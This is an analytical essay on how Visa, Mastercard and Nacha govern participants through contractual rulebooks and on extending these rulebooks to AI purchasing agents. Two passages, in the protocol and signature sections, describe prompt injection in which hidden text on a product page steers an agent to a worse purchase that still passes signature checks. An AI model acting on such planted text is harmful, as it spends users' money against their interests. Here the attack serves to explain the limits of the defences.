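# Payment Network Rulebooks as a Model for Private Governance of AI Agents

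## How card networks and ACH operators govern by contract

A payment network moves money between customers of different banks, and the participating banks agree by contract to follow its rulebook. Visa and Mastercard are the best-known card networks. In the United States, a separate system called the automated clearing house (ACH) moves wages, bill payments and other funds directly between bank accounts, under rules that an association called Nacha writes. Many of the rules in these rulebooks are technical, covering matters such as message formats and settlement times. The rest concern conduct, such as how a shop must identify itself to buyers, what a bank must check before it lets a business take payments, and who pays when something goes wrong. Although no legislature passed these rules, they apply to many millions of businesses, most of which have never dealt with the network directly.

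Whether a private rulebook could govern AI agents as it governs merchants is an open question. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or firm, such as buying, without approval of each step. The company that offers it to users is the agent provider. Payment networks already expect agents to shop. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months. But agents do many things besides pay, and a rulebook for their conduct would need something to make it binding. Payment networks make their rules binding through a chain of contracts.

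### The parties to a payment

Mastercard, in a securities filing, counts four participants in its network besides itself: the account holder, the issuer, the merchant and the acquirer. The issuer is the bank that gave the account holder the card. The acquirer is the bank or processor that connects the merchant to the network and takes responsibility for that merchant. When an account holder buys a $100 pair of shoes online with the card, the merchant sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, the acquirer passes them to the network, and the network forwards them to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines within seconds, and its response returns by the same route.

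The money usually follows within a day or two. The issuer pays the acquirer $100 less the interchange fee, which the acquirer owes the issuer on each purchase and usually passes on to the shop. The acquirer deducts its own fee and credits the shop with the rest. The issuer collects the full $100 from the shopper. Mastercard doesn't lend to the shopper or keep an account for the shop; it bills issuers, acquirers and other market participants.

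An ACH debit involves similar parties in a different order. Suppose a gym collects a $40 monthly fee from a member's bank account. The gym is the originator, the business whose instruction starts the payment. It sends the instruction to its own bank, the originating bank (originating depository financial institution, or ODFI), normally in a file with many others. The ODFI passes the file to an ACH operator, which sorts the payments and delivers each to its receiving bank, or RDFI. The RDFI takes $40 out of the member's account, the two banks settle, and the ODFI credits the gym.

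A card issuer approves each purchase before the customer takes the goods, but a bank receiving an ACH debit does not approve it in advance. When a gym collects a membership fee by ACH debit, the member's bank (the RDFI) has normally never seen the form on which the member agreed to the fee. Under Nacha's rules, the gym's bank (the ODFI) promises that the member agreed, and the RDFI relies on that promise. The RDFI can return the payment afterwards.

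| Role | Card purchase | ACH debit |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Cardholder | Account holder |
| Payer's bank | Issuer | RDFI |
| Writer of the rules | Card network | Nacha |
| Carrier of the messages | Usually the card network | Federal Reserve or The Clearing House |
| Payee's bank, which answers for the payee | Acquirer | ODFI |
| Payee | Merchant | Originator |

Nacha (2026) describes its work as governing the ACH network and developing its rules, on which member institutions vote. It does not handle the payments themselves. Two operators run the system from day to day: the Federal Reserve Banks, through FedACH, and The Clearing House, a company owned by large commercial banks, through its Electronic Payments Network. ACH therefore separates writing rules from carrying payments, while Visa and Mastercard do both. The ACH arrangement is a useful precedent for AI agents because it shows that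 a rule-writer need not own the infrastructure to which its rules apply.

### From the network to the merchant

Flow-down means that a bank passes network rules on to its customers through its contracts with them. The 2 June 2026 edition of Mastercard's rulebook sets out each link in this chain of contracts.

The chain of contracts begins with a licence. Before a firm may issue cards or bring in merchants, Mastercard must approve it, and the firm must sign the licence and pay the fees (Mastercard, 2026). A financial institution that applies must already be supervised by a government authority, and Mastercard may still reject it at its sole discretion.

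Rule 2.2.1 then requires the licensed bank to be "entirely responsible for" its card business, to control every aspect of it, and not to transfer that responsibility to anyone else. The bank must monitor its own compliance continuously and be able to demonstrate that it does so when Mastercard asks. It must also keep "a significant economic interest" in each of its activities, a requirement that seems intended to stop banks from renting out their licence and keeping no stake in what happens under it.

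Many firms take part through a sponsoring bank, and Mastercard's rule 2.2.2 covers them. They include affiliates (institutions that join under another member), co-brand partners such as an airline with its name on a card, and programme managers, typically financial technology companies that run a card programme while a bank issues the cards. The sponsor must "cause" each firm to comply with the standards that apply to that firm. It is also liable, to Mastercard and to every other licensed bank, for all their card activities and for any breach of the rules or the law, even if it tried to prevent the breach. An issuer that has never heard of a programme manager can therefore still hold its sponsor to account.

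Mastercard has been tightening this link. For any registration made or renewed since 20 May 2025, a bank needs Mastercard's specific approval before it sponsors a programme manager, and Mastercard can withdraw that approval at any time without notice. The previous year's edition of the rulebook (Mastercard, 2025) had no separate eligibility rule for such sponsors, but the 2026 edition has one. Mastercard can evidently adapt its rulebook to a new kind of intermediary within about a year, which is much faster than most legislation.

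Under Mastercard's rules 5.1 to 5.2, merchants join the network through an acquirer, which must sign a written agreement directly with each merchant. Before signing, the acquirer must verify that the merchant is a genuine business, protects card data and complies with the law. The agreement must contain the substance of many Mastercard standards, and none of its terms may conflict with any standard. An acquirer that omits a required standard from the agreement is still responsible for it.

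Mastercard's standards require an online shop to show its street address before the buyer enters a card number. If a shop breaks this rule, Mastercard can notify the shop's acquirer instead of pursuing the shop itself. The acquirer must then promptly get the shop to stop the violation at every location their agreements cover, even if the notice concerned only one. Mastercard may also charge the acquirer a noncompliance assessment, the network's term for a fine. Whether the acquirer can recover that money from the shop depends on its contract with the shop.

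The chain can have more links. A payment facilitator signs up small sellers itself and passes their sales to an acquirer. Visa estimates in a factsheet that 64 million of its more than 175 million merchant locations come through payment facilitators. Online marketplaces add another layer, and Mastercard requires those that take cards on behalf of outside sellers to verify each seller's identity and bind each one to a contract that forbids sales the seller knows, or should know, to be fraudulent. Mastercard also makes the acquirer responsible for the suppliers that a merchant uses in connection with its card business. That clause is general and may well cover an agent provider whose product runs a shop's checkout.

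Mastercard takes a more direct approach with the owners of cash machines. Like merchants, they contract with an acquirer. Mastercard does not sign that contract, but it must include the owner's acknowledgement that Mastercard has the right to enforce its standards.

Visa uses the same structure. It describes its published rules as governing the participation of its "financial institution clients", and refers readers to the agreement with their acquirer for additional requirements. In ACH, the originator agrees to follow Nacha's rules in its contract with the ODFI. Where a payroll company or another third-party sender acts as an intermediary between them, its own contracts pass on the obligation to follow the rules.

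This arrangement lets the network reach millions of businesses while supervising only thousands of banks. ACH is more concentrated still. PaymentsFirst's *Nacha Releases 2025 Top 50 ACH Originators and Receivers* attributes 91.4% of commercial ACH volume to the 50 largest originating institutions, so a few dozen banks are responsible for most of what businesses send. The drawback is that the network relies on banks to police merchants who pay them fees. Liability is meant to outweigh those fees, but where it is too small or arrives too late, the contracts alone will not make a bank examine its merchants closely.

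### Origins and scale

Banks built both systems for their own use. Bank of America launched the BankAmericard in California in 1958 and began licensing it to other banks in 1966. The licensees competed for the same customers but had to honour one another's cards, and they had no good way to settle disputes or control fraud. In 1970 they took over the programme through a jointly owned company led by Dee Hock, a Seattle banker. Hock organised it as a membership body in which rival banks agreed to follow common rules but still competed in everything else. It took the name Visa in 1976. In 1966 another group of banks had formed the association that became Mastercard. Mastercard sold shares to the public in 2006 and Visa did so in 2008, so the banks that accept the rules no longer own the networks as they once did.

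ACH began because Californian bankers worried that they would have more paper cheques than they could process. The first automated clearing house opened in California in 1972. Banks in other regions followed and formed their own associations, and in 1974 the regional associations founded Nacha so that payments could move between regions under a single set of rules. The rules of both card networks and ACH came from firms that needed one another's cooperation and stood to lose money without it, whereas agent providers do not obviously need one another in that way.

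Today's networks are very large. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists nearly 14,500 financial institutions and those 175 million merchant locations, or about 12,000 locations per institution. Visa carried 329 billion transactions worth $16.7 trillion in its fiscal year 2025. According to PYMNTS, it had 5.2 billion payment credentials (cards and their digital equivalents) in circulation by October 2026. Mastercard processed more than 175 billion transactions in 2025, according to board chair Merit Janow's annual letter to shareholders.

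ACH carries fewer payments but far more money. Nacha's *2025 ACH Network Volume and Value* (2026) reports 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion for the year, or nearly 141 million payments a day. Debits like the gym's accounted for 19.6 billion payments and $31.7 trillion. The rest were credits, in which the originator sends money, as an employer does when paying wages. The average ACH payment was about $2,600, compared with about $50 for a Visa transaction. Some ACH payments never reach an operator, mostly because the payer and payee use the same bank. Nacha (2026) counted 6.9 billion of those, bringing the total to 42.1 billion.

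### Merchants and AI agents as objects of rules

In private governance, a body other than the state makes and enforces rules of conduct for parties that have accepted them in order to get something they want. Card rules are a strong case because a shop that refuses them cannot take cards, whereas a voluntary code of ethics is a weak case because a firm that ignores it may lose nothing. The shop's consent is legally valid, but in practice it has rather little choice. Private governance is also subject to public law. Mastercard reserves the sole right to interpret and enforce its rules, but it requires its banks to obey the law and does not make them do anything the law unambiguously prohibits.

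Merchants are well suited to governance by contract because they can sign contracts, hold money and pay fines. An AI agent can do none of these in its own name because the law does not treat it as a person, so any rule about its conduct has to bind a person or company behind it. The agent provider is the natural candidate because it chooses the model, sets the limits on what the agent may do and can change both.

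The existing chain of contracts does not automatically cover the agent provider. If an agent buys the $100 shoes, the acquirer is responsible for the shop and the issuer has a contract with the cardholder. The agent provider is on the buyer's side, where card rules have traditionally dealt only with a consumer. No bank is responsible for the provider unless the network gives it a role, such as a sponsored firm or a new kind of registered participant. This seems to be the main gap in the analogy, but it lies in the contracts, which a network can redraft.

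Identifying an agent is harder than identifying a merchant. Mastercard's test for where an online merchant is located requires it to do business in the country, hold the necessary permits there, meet local tax rules and accept the jurisdiction of the local courts. A post office box or a server does not count. An agent's provider could meet these requirements, but the agent may run as thousands of copies at once, and an update can change how all of them behave overnight. An acquirer that examined a furniture shop in January still has a fair idea of it in June, but an examination of an agent may be out of date much sooner. Rules for agents would have to settle what counts as one agent, and how much it may change before someone must examine it again.

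Much of what an agent might do wrong also leaves no trace in a payment system. When a cheated buyer disputes a charge, both the issuer and the acquirer see the dispute. But an agent that sends false messages or bypasses a website's access controls may never pay for anything, in which case no issuer or acquirer has a reason to notice. The threat of losing access to payments would still matter to a provider whose agents need to buy things, but it would have little effect on one whose agents only write code.

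An agent may have real authority to pay and still buy something its user did not want, such as an item in the wrong size, a booking for the wrong date, or ten boxes instead of one. In such a misauthorised purchase, no thief has used the card, and the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. Card rules rarely had to address this problem when people did their own shopping.

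## What payment networks already require of AI agents

In April 2026 Visa added rules for purchases by AI agents to its rulebook. They give the agent provider a recognised role with duties, which card rules had not done before for anyone on the buyer's side. Mastercard has moved in the same direction through a programme called Agent Pay, which its rulebook now mentions. Both networks have also published technical standards that let a shop or bank check which agent is buying and on whose behalf. These measures deal mainly with identity and authority, and much less with whether the agent buys the right thing.

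### Visa's rules of April 2026

Visa's new framework for agentic payments dates from 18 April, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). It applies to providers that buy things for consumers on predetermined instructions, according to a summary by the three lawyers' firm, Stinson (*Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework*, 2026).

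*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, lists four duties for the provider: register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records that include the details of each transaction. These duties are meant to create a chain of authorisation that the provider can defend if the user later disputes a purchase.

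Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $100. According to Goodwin, the provider must be able to show that the instruction came from this user and not from someone who had taken over the user's account. It must also stop the agent from exceeding the $100 limit. If the user disputes the charge a month later, the provider must still have a record of both the instruction and the purchase.

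FBT Gibbons, another American law firm, describes the rule text more narrowly. It reports that the Visa Core Rules now require identity verification that meets the specifications of Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's set of services for agent purchases, and the use of a token issued through it. A token is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions, so a copied one is of little use to a thief.

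Both law firms' accounts are secondary, and FBT Gibbons discloses that it used generative AI tools to prepare its article. The firms agree that Visa now addresses agents expressly, but Goodwin refers to the networks' "rules or guidance" without separating the two. The four duties Goodwin lists are therefore a fair guide to what Visa expects, though perhaps not to its exact wording. *Market Pulse*, a newsletter from the technology vendor TinyFish, adds that Visa requires "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and the retention of order confirmations for 120 days. The 120-day figure needs more caution because neither law firm mentions it.

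Visa leaves proprietary information and some security details out of the public edition of its rulebook and treats its full notices to members as non-public. Withholding this material may be reasonable for fraud controls, which work better when fraudsters cannot read them. It would be a serious drawback in a rulebook for the general conduct of AI agents, because users and researchers could not tell what standard a provider had agreed to meet.

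Registration mostly establishes who is responsible for an agent. When a company applies to request tokens, Visa has the token service provider collect legal, business and technical information about it. The optional fields include a trade name, a street address and a business identifier from the data company Dun & Bradstreet. These details help a network find the company behind an agent but reveal little about how the agent behaves. Visa seems to be moving towards assessing behaviour too. At its payments forum on 10 June, Visa (2026) announced an Agentic Registry and a product called Agent Scoring, whose name suggests that Visa will rate agents as well as list them.

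Goodwin expects that a provider that follows the network rules will probably avoid network fines. The user can still sue the provider for breach of contract or for letting the agent exceed its authority.

### Mastercard's programmes and its rulebook

Mastercard launched Agent Pay on 29 April 2025 and named Microsoft as a partner (Mastercard, 2025). The programme introduced agentic tokens, which adapt the technology behind contactless phone payments and saved cards. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it may transact, and gives each one a unique identity. Under Visa's rules, as Goodwin describes them, the provider must register instead. Mastercard's approach makes it easier to suspend one faulty agent without cutting off the whole company.

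FBT Gibbons found no agent-specific terms in Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules and concluded that Mastercard governs agents through product programmes instead. Mastercard's main rulebook, which is a separate manual, now refers to the Agent Pay programme. Rule 9.2.4 of the 2 June 2026 edition requires operators of certain digital wallets to follow the standards of each programme they join, and gives the "Mastercard Agent Pay Program Standards" as an example. The rulebook's definitions still have no entry for an AI agent or an agentic token.

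Mastercard's definition of its binding standards includes guides, announcements and bulletins, as amended from time to time. Mastercard can therefore change its requirements for agent providers by revising a programme document, without amending the main rulebook.

The wallet rules also offer a way to bind the agent's provider directly. A pass-through wallet stores a user's card details and sends them to more than one merchant, roughly as a shopping agent must. A wallet operator that is not a bank can sign its own agreement with Mastercard as a "Digital Activity Customer". Rule 9.2.5 then makes it responsible, to Mastercard and to every other member, for all acts or omissions arising from the wallet's performance. An agent provider with such an agreement would not need a bank to sponsor it and answer for it. But the fit is imperfect, because Mastercard defines a pass-through wallet by payments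 that the cardholder initiates, and an agent may initiate a payment itself.

Several of the obligations on wallet operators are rules of conduct in the ordinary sense:

- An operator may use transaction data only to start a transaction, so it could not use the same data to target advertising.
- It must not override the user's choice of default payment account.
- It must let Mastercard review and approve every screen on which a user might pay with a Mastercard account.
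- It must not reward users for making some other card their default.

The ban on rewards protects Mastercard's business more than it protects the user. Mastercard also requires operators to be tested and certified before they join and continually afterward, and it can suspend their access to tokens at its sole discretion.

Verifiable Intent, one of two newer Mastercard projects that extend the programme, is an open specification for recording what a user authorised an agent to do, in a form that others can check. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that it builds on standards from the FIDO Alliance (which develops passwordless login), EMVCo (the card industry's technical body) and two internet standards organisations. An executive at the payment company Checkout.com told PYMNTS that it lets the right parties validate a user's intent without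 sharing too much sensitive data. Mastercard plans to build it into Agent Pay, but its use remains voluntary until Mastercard does so and makes it compulsory.

Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard (2026) announced on 10 June, covers agents that buy from and sell to one another, often for very small sums. More than 30 companies backed it at launch, including Stripe, Coinbase and Cloudflare. According to Nilson Report's *Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machine-to-Machine Payments*, Mastercard wrote onboarding rules for merchants, checks customers' identities, and applies spending controls under which only verified vouchers count as payment. An agent that designs a marketing campaign could take payment this way. Here Mastercard does work it normally leaves to banks, perhaps because an acquirer could hardly afford to vet a seller that earns fractions of a cent per sale.

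### Nacha and agents that pay by bank transfer

Nacha does not appear to have adopted any rule for AI agents. Its existing rules still apply to payments that agents arrange, because they impose duties on the originator and its bank (the ODFI) regardless of the software either uses. If an agent signs its user up for a gym and accepts monthly ACH debits, the gym's bank still warrants that the member authorized the debits. The gym and its bank therefore bear the risk that an agent's click does not count as authorization.

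The gym may be unable to tell that an agent clicked, and the member's bank is even less able to. ACH has no counterpart to the card networks' agent registration or agent tokens. Nacha could require originators to flag payments that agents set up, which would at least let banks compare return rates for agents and people. For now, ACH shows that general rules can cover agents without mentioning them, but only by holding other parties responsible for conduct they cannot see.

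### One purchase from instruction to payment

The card networks' rules and protocols each cover a different part of a purchase. In one example, a user wants running shoes for at most $100, and the provider has already registered with Visa.

The user first adds a card to the agent. The provider receives a token in place of the card number and enrols it in Visa Intelligent Commerce. It then sends Visa the user's instruction, which the provider can later update or cancel. So if the user finds a pair in a local shop that afternoon, the provider can withdraw the agent's authority before the agent spends anything.

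The agent now visits an online shop. Many shops block automated visitors, so this one needs a way to tell a customer's agent from a bot that copies prices or tests stolen cards. Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 for this purpose. The protocol uses RFC 9421, a published standard for signing chosen parts of a web request, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The agent signs with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts on the way.

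FBT Gibbons describes three elements in the exchange. An agent recognition signature proves that the network has approved the agent, and Visa also has the agent indicate its intent, so a shop can treat browsing differently from buying. A consumer identity object links the agent to a customer profile that the shop may hold, which might let the user keep a loyalty discount. Finally, a payment container signature covers a hash of the payment credentials. The hash is a short digest that changes if the credentials change, so the shop can tell whether someone has swapped them.

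Mastercard's equivalent requires less work from the shop. Under the acceptance framework in Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*, the check can run on the content delivery network (the outside servers that deliver many shops' pages), and the shop needs no new code. The agent then fills in the ordinary checkout form with a version of its token that fits the standard card fields.

Neither network's recognition check alone shows the shop what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this information through two records called mandates. An intent mandate records the user's limits, such as running shoes in a given size for under $100. A cart mandate records the actual basket and its price. Both are cryptographically signed, so a shop or issuer can compare what the agent is buying with what the user approved. FBT Gibbons notes that this also counters some prompt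 injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a message redirects an AI model, because altering the order on its way to the payment system breaks the signature.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, focuses on the payment itself. It uses a shared payment token that works only at one merchant and for one cart total, and the AI model never handles the user's card details. If the agent has a token for an $85 basket at one shoe shop, a manipulated model cannot spend it elsewhere. A provider could combine this with a recognition check and a mandate, since each covers a different step.

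Visa promises in *Security and Trust* that when the agent pays, the network will check the purchase in real time against the limits the user set. The issuer approves or declines as usual, and the provider reports the outcome to Visa.

| Element | What a valid one establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recognition signature (Visa) | The network has approved this agent | Whether the agent follows instructions |
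| Consumer identity object (Visa) | The agent has a link to a particular customer | Whether the customer wants this item |
| Payment container signature (Visa) | Nobody has swapped the payment credentials | Whether the price and goods are right |
| Intent mandate (AP2) | The user approved these limits | How to fill the gaps between them |
| Cart mandate (AP2) | The signature covers this basket and price | Whether the basket serves the user's purpose |
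| Shared payment token (ACP) | The payment can go only to this shop, for this total | Whether the agent chose the right shop |

### Customer-initiated or merchant-initiated

Card networks sort payments into two categories. In a customer-initiated payment, the cardholder takes part at the moment of purchase and can prove who they are. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the merchant charges a saved card with permission the cardholder gave earlier. The networks tie each later charge to the original one. Mastercard does this with a trace ID, and Visa with an original transaction ID, which also helps issuers identify individual subscriptions and confirm that the customer agreed to them.

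Suppose the user tells the agent to buy the shoes once the price falls below $100, and three weeks later it buys a pair from a shop the user has never bought from. The user took no part at the moment of payment, so the purchase is not customer-initiated in the usual sense. But the shop didn't initiate it either, and has no earlier transaction with the user to refer back to. FBT Gibbons reports that no network rule creates a separate category for this case, even though Visa now has express provisions on agents.

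The category affects whether the payment goes through. Online shops often use 3-D Secure, a system in which the card issuer assesses the buyer using up to 150 pieces of data, including the device, its location and how the buyer types. An agent running in a data centre has no typing rhythm, and its IP address resembles a bot's. The issuer then tends to ask for proof that a person is present, typically a code sent by text message. The agent cannot receive the code, so the purchase fails.

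FBT Gibbons describes two workarounds. A shop or payment platform can request authentication without the cardholder present if it links the request to an earlier authenticated mandate. The other workaround is an exemption for secure corporate payments, which the industry designed for company purchasing, not consumers. Issuers apply both unevenly, so approval rates vary. Visa is also using passkeys, which let people confirm their identity with a fingerprint or face scan on their own device. Visa reports that issuing banks in Europe have completed live agent purchases with passkeys, in support of the EU requirement for strong customer authentication. Passkeys seem the more durable solution because the person provides the proof of identity, and the agent doesn't have to pass as a person.

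A rulebook for other kinds of agent conduct would have the same problem. Many existing rules assume either that a person acts at a given moment or that a firm acts under standing permission. An agent uses standing permission to make new choices, which may involve parties its user has never heard of.

### What a valid signature does not show

Analyses from 2026 suggest that a valid signature under any of these protocols does not show that the purchase matched the request. The signature can show who signed a message and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted.

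Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit its user set, but with only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user never mentioned connection times, since any human traveller would have thought of them. The provider could have met all four of Visa's duties by registering, verifying the instruction, enforcing the limits and keeping the records, and the ticket would still be useless. This is a misauthorised purchase, and the rules on conduct alone do not determine who pays for it.

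The records that networks now require probably would not explain such a mistake, though better ones would help. TinyFish argues that order confirmations show what the system processed, but not how the agent interpreted "under $500" or why it chose one option over another. That seems right, but even a full log of the agent's reasoning might not show the true cause of its choice. Prompt injection adds to the problem. Suppose a seller hides text on a product page that makes the agent pick a worse pair of shoes for $99. The order is within the limit, the agent signs it, and it passes every later check because the manipulation came before the signature.

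Visa's own publications acknowledge gaps in the current arrangements for agent payments. A paper from its consulting arm tells banks that existing systems can be extended to support passkeys, tokens and the Trusted Agent Protocol, but that purchases with no human present require new models for verifiable intent signatures, agent attestation, structured cart data and liability. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adds that chargeback deadlines and evidence rules are designed for commerce at human speed, usually with one clear order to examine. It says that once agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is "no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong".

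Goodwin recommends that providers state how much discretion the agent has over matters the user left out, have the agent pause for approval when the merchant or amount is unusual, and warn the user about harsh terms, such as a ban on refunds, before the agent buys. These suggestions go further than the four duties, but Goodwin acknowledges that an agent becomes less useful the more often it stops to ask. A network could still make some of them compulsory. For example, a rule requiring a pause above a set amount would be easy to write and audit.

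### Pilots and binding duties

Few of these measures bind anyone who has not chosen to join. Visa's April provisions are in its rulebook, and Mastercard's programme standards bind the wallet operators that take part in Agent Pay. The Trusted Agent Protocol, AP2, ACP and Verifiable Intent are technical specifications, which are binding only where a rule or contract requires their use. FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's rules require use of the Intelligent Commerce specifications. A provider can also avoid card rules by having its agents pay in stablecoins.

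Much of the published activity is testing. Visa says its Agentic Ready programme lets banks try agent purchases in controlled conditions with live cards and real merchants. Visa (2026) counted more than 50 partners when the programme opened in Asia Pacific in April 2026. That month, Visa also introduced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection for firms that want to make or accept agent payments, as a pilot with seven named partners, including AWS (Visa, 2026). It works with several protocols, including ACP, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments*.

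In 2025, Mastercard planned to enable all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by that year's holiday season, starting with customers of Citi and U.S. Bank. Enabling a card means only that an agent could use it. In New Zealand, Mastercard reported a first purchase of cinema tickets with a Westpac debit card. The issuer, acquirer and merchant could all see that an agent was buying. That visibility matters for later enforcement, because a network can compare agents' dispute rates with people's only if it can tell their purchases apart.

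Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by October 2026, which is better evidence of real use than any pilot. But neither that figure nor Mastercard's count of enabled cardholders shows how many purchases agents complete, or how many of those purchases users dispute. In early December 2026, Visa's rules were less than eight months old, and there was not yet a public record of a network punishing an agent provider for breaking them.

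## Measuring misconduct with dispute and return rates

Visa and Nacha could not inspect every business that their rules cover, so they detect misconduct by counting complaints. A cardholder whose shoes never arrive has a reason to dispute the charge, because a successful dispute gets the money back. A bank customer who finds an unfamiliar $40 debit has the same reason to report it. For each business, the network divides the number of these reports by the number of payments, then looks into the businesses with the highest rates.

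The customers' banks have less at stake, so the rules give them added reasons to report misconduct. Visa requires issuers to report fraud. Nacha charges the originating bank (the ODFI) a fee for each unauthorised debit and passes the fee to the receiving bank (the RDFI) to cover part of the cost of handling the return. Nacha's *Improving ACH Network Quality*, a summary of the rule changes that created the fee, gave an expected range of $3.50 to $5.50.

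### Visa's ratio

In 2025 Visa merged its separate fraud and dispute programmes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). Each month, Visa calculates one ratio for every merchant and acquirer:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled card-not-present transactions

In card-not-present transactions, mostly online purchases, the buyer does not present the card in person. A fraud report is an issuer's notice that a payment was fraudulent, and a dispute is a formal attempt to reverse a payment. In most regions, Visa classes a merchant as excessive if its ratio is at least 1.5% and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes combined in the month. Before April 2026, the ratio threshold in the United States, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific was 2.2%. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, a list of changes to network rules, shows no later revision.

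Suppose a shop makes 200,000 online sales in a month, and issuers file 1,400 fraud reports and 1,800 disputes about them. The total of 3,200 gives a ratio of 1.6%, just above the limit. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, from the payment company Checkout.com, gives the fee as $8 for each fraud report or dispute, so the shop's fees for the month would be $25,600. Visa waives fees the first time it identifies a merchant as over the limit in any 12-month period.

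The shop may have had far fewer than 3,200 bad sales. According to Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs*, a payment that appears as both a fraud report and a dispute counts twice, so the total could come from as few as 1,800 sales. Visa also ignores who wins each dispute, since waiting for the results could take months. A dishonest complaint therefore counts as much as an honest one. This matters less if most shops receive a similar share of dishonest complaints, but it is unfair to a shop whose customers abuse the process.

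Merchants also cannot keep fraud out of their ratios by shifting the loss to someone else. If an issuer has confirmed a buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, a liability shift (a rule that moves fraud losses from one party to another) leaves the loss with the issuer and stops it from raising a fraud dispute. But *The fraud report is a third ledger* (Berryman, 2026) points out that the issuer must still report the fraud, and that report enters the merchant's ratio. A rulebook for AI agents could usefully do the same, counting an agent provider's failures even if the provider bought insurance or passed its losses to users.

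### Minimum counts and small offenders

A much worse shop might have 1,000 disputes over undelivered goods on only 5,000 sales, and no fraud reports. Its ratio would be 20%, more than 13 times the limit, but it would still pass Visa's excessive-merchant test because its count is below 1,500.

A minimum number of disputes is sensible, because a shop with 20 sales and one unlucky dispute already has a ratio of 5%. But chance cannot explain 1,000 disputes on 5,000 sales, since a shop with a true rate of 1.5% would expect about 75. Visa's previous dispute programme would have caught such a shop. Chase's *Visa Dispute & Fraud Monitoring Programs Guide* (2022) puts that programme's excessive level at 1,000 disputes and 1.8%, and its standard level at 100 disputes and 0.9%.

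Visa now depends more on acquirers to deal with such shops. It calculates the same ratio across all of an acquirer's merchants and classes the acquirer as "above standard" from 0.5% and as excessive from 0.7%. Under the fee schedule that Checkout.com describes, an above-standard acquirer pays $4 per fraud report or dispute. Once an acquirer is excessive, an $8 fee applies to each report or dispute involving any of its merchants with a ratio of 0.5% or more, which would cost our shop $8,000. But in a portfolio of ten million sales, the shop's 1,000 disputes add only 0.01 percentage points to the acquirer's ratio. Stripe also lists a lower merchant tier, starting at five reports and 0.5%, at which Visa may charge fees. So the shop could still pay fees, depending on Visa's discretion and how the acquirer's other merchants behave.

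Visa has started to close this gap in one region. Since October 2026, its Merchant Elevated Risk Program has covered Asia-Pacific businesses that are too new or too small for the main test. Visa considers several signals together, including fraud, disputes and the share of payments that issuers decline, and doesn't publish its thresholds. Secret thresholds are harder to game, but they leave an honest business unsure of what it must achieve. That would be a drawback in a rulebook that asks agent providers to consent to its terms.

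| Test | What the network counts | Divided by | Limit | Minimum count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, merchant | Fraud reports and disputes | The same month's settled card-not-present sales | 1.5% in most regions | 1,500 in most regions |
| Visa, acquirer | The same, for all its merchants | The same, for all its merchants | 0.5% above standard, 0.7% excessive | 1,500 in most regions |
| Mastercard, merchant | Chargebacks (payments reversed through a dispute) | The previous month's payments | 1.5%, with a higher tier at 3% | 100, or 300 for the higher tier |
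| Nacha, originator | Debits returned as unauthorised | Debits originated over 60 days or two calendar months | 0.5% | None in the formula |

### Nacha's return rates and inquiries

A return rate is the share of an originator's ACH debits that receiving banks send back. Nacha (2025) gives the example of an originator with 100,000 debits over April and May, of which banks return 500 as unauthorised, putting the originator exactly at the 0.5% threshold. The count includes several return codes. One of them, R11, covers a debit that the customer authorised but that broke the terms, perhaps by taking the wrong amount. Such a debit is similar to a misauthorised purchase by an agent.

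Nacha also sets a 15% limit on returns of every kind and a 3% limit on "administrative" returns, which mostly result from closed accounts and wrong account numbers. Cone's *Nacha Fines Explained*, a July 2026 guide from a payments association, gives the administrative limit as 1%, but Nacha's own 2025 guide and its earlier summary of the rule both give 3%. The 1% may be left over from the old threshold for unauthorised returns, which Nacha cut from 1% to 0.5% in the same rule change.

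Nacha doesn't treat the administrative and overall limits as hard thresholds. According to its *ACH Return Rates and the Case for Transparency* (2019), an originator can keep unauthorised returns below 0.5% by getting proper authorisation for every debit, whereas the other kinds of return have many causes. A lender whose customers have little money will see many debits bounce even if it hasn't cheated anyone.

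An inquiry starts with return data from the ACH operators. If an originator's return rate seems to be above 0.5%, Nacha writes to its ODFI, which has ten banking days to answer. According to Cone, the answer must include the originator's legal and trading names, its volume and actual return rate, how it obtains authorisation, and the date the bank last reviewed its limits. The ODFI must either dispute Nacha's figure or explain it and submit a plan to bring the rate below 0.5% within 30 days. Nacha then monitors the rate for another 180 days. If the ODFI ignores the letter, misses the deadline or lets the rate rise again, the case moves to Nacha's system of fines.

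An originator above the 3% or 15% level gets a more lenient process, in which the high rate only prompts an inquiry. Nacha's staff review the bank's explanation and may close the case. Otherwise, they send it to a panel of industry peers, which decides whether to order a reduction in the rate.

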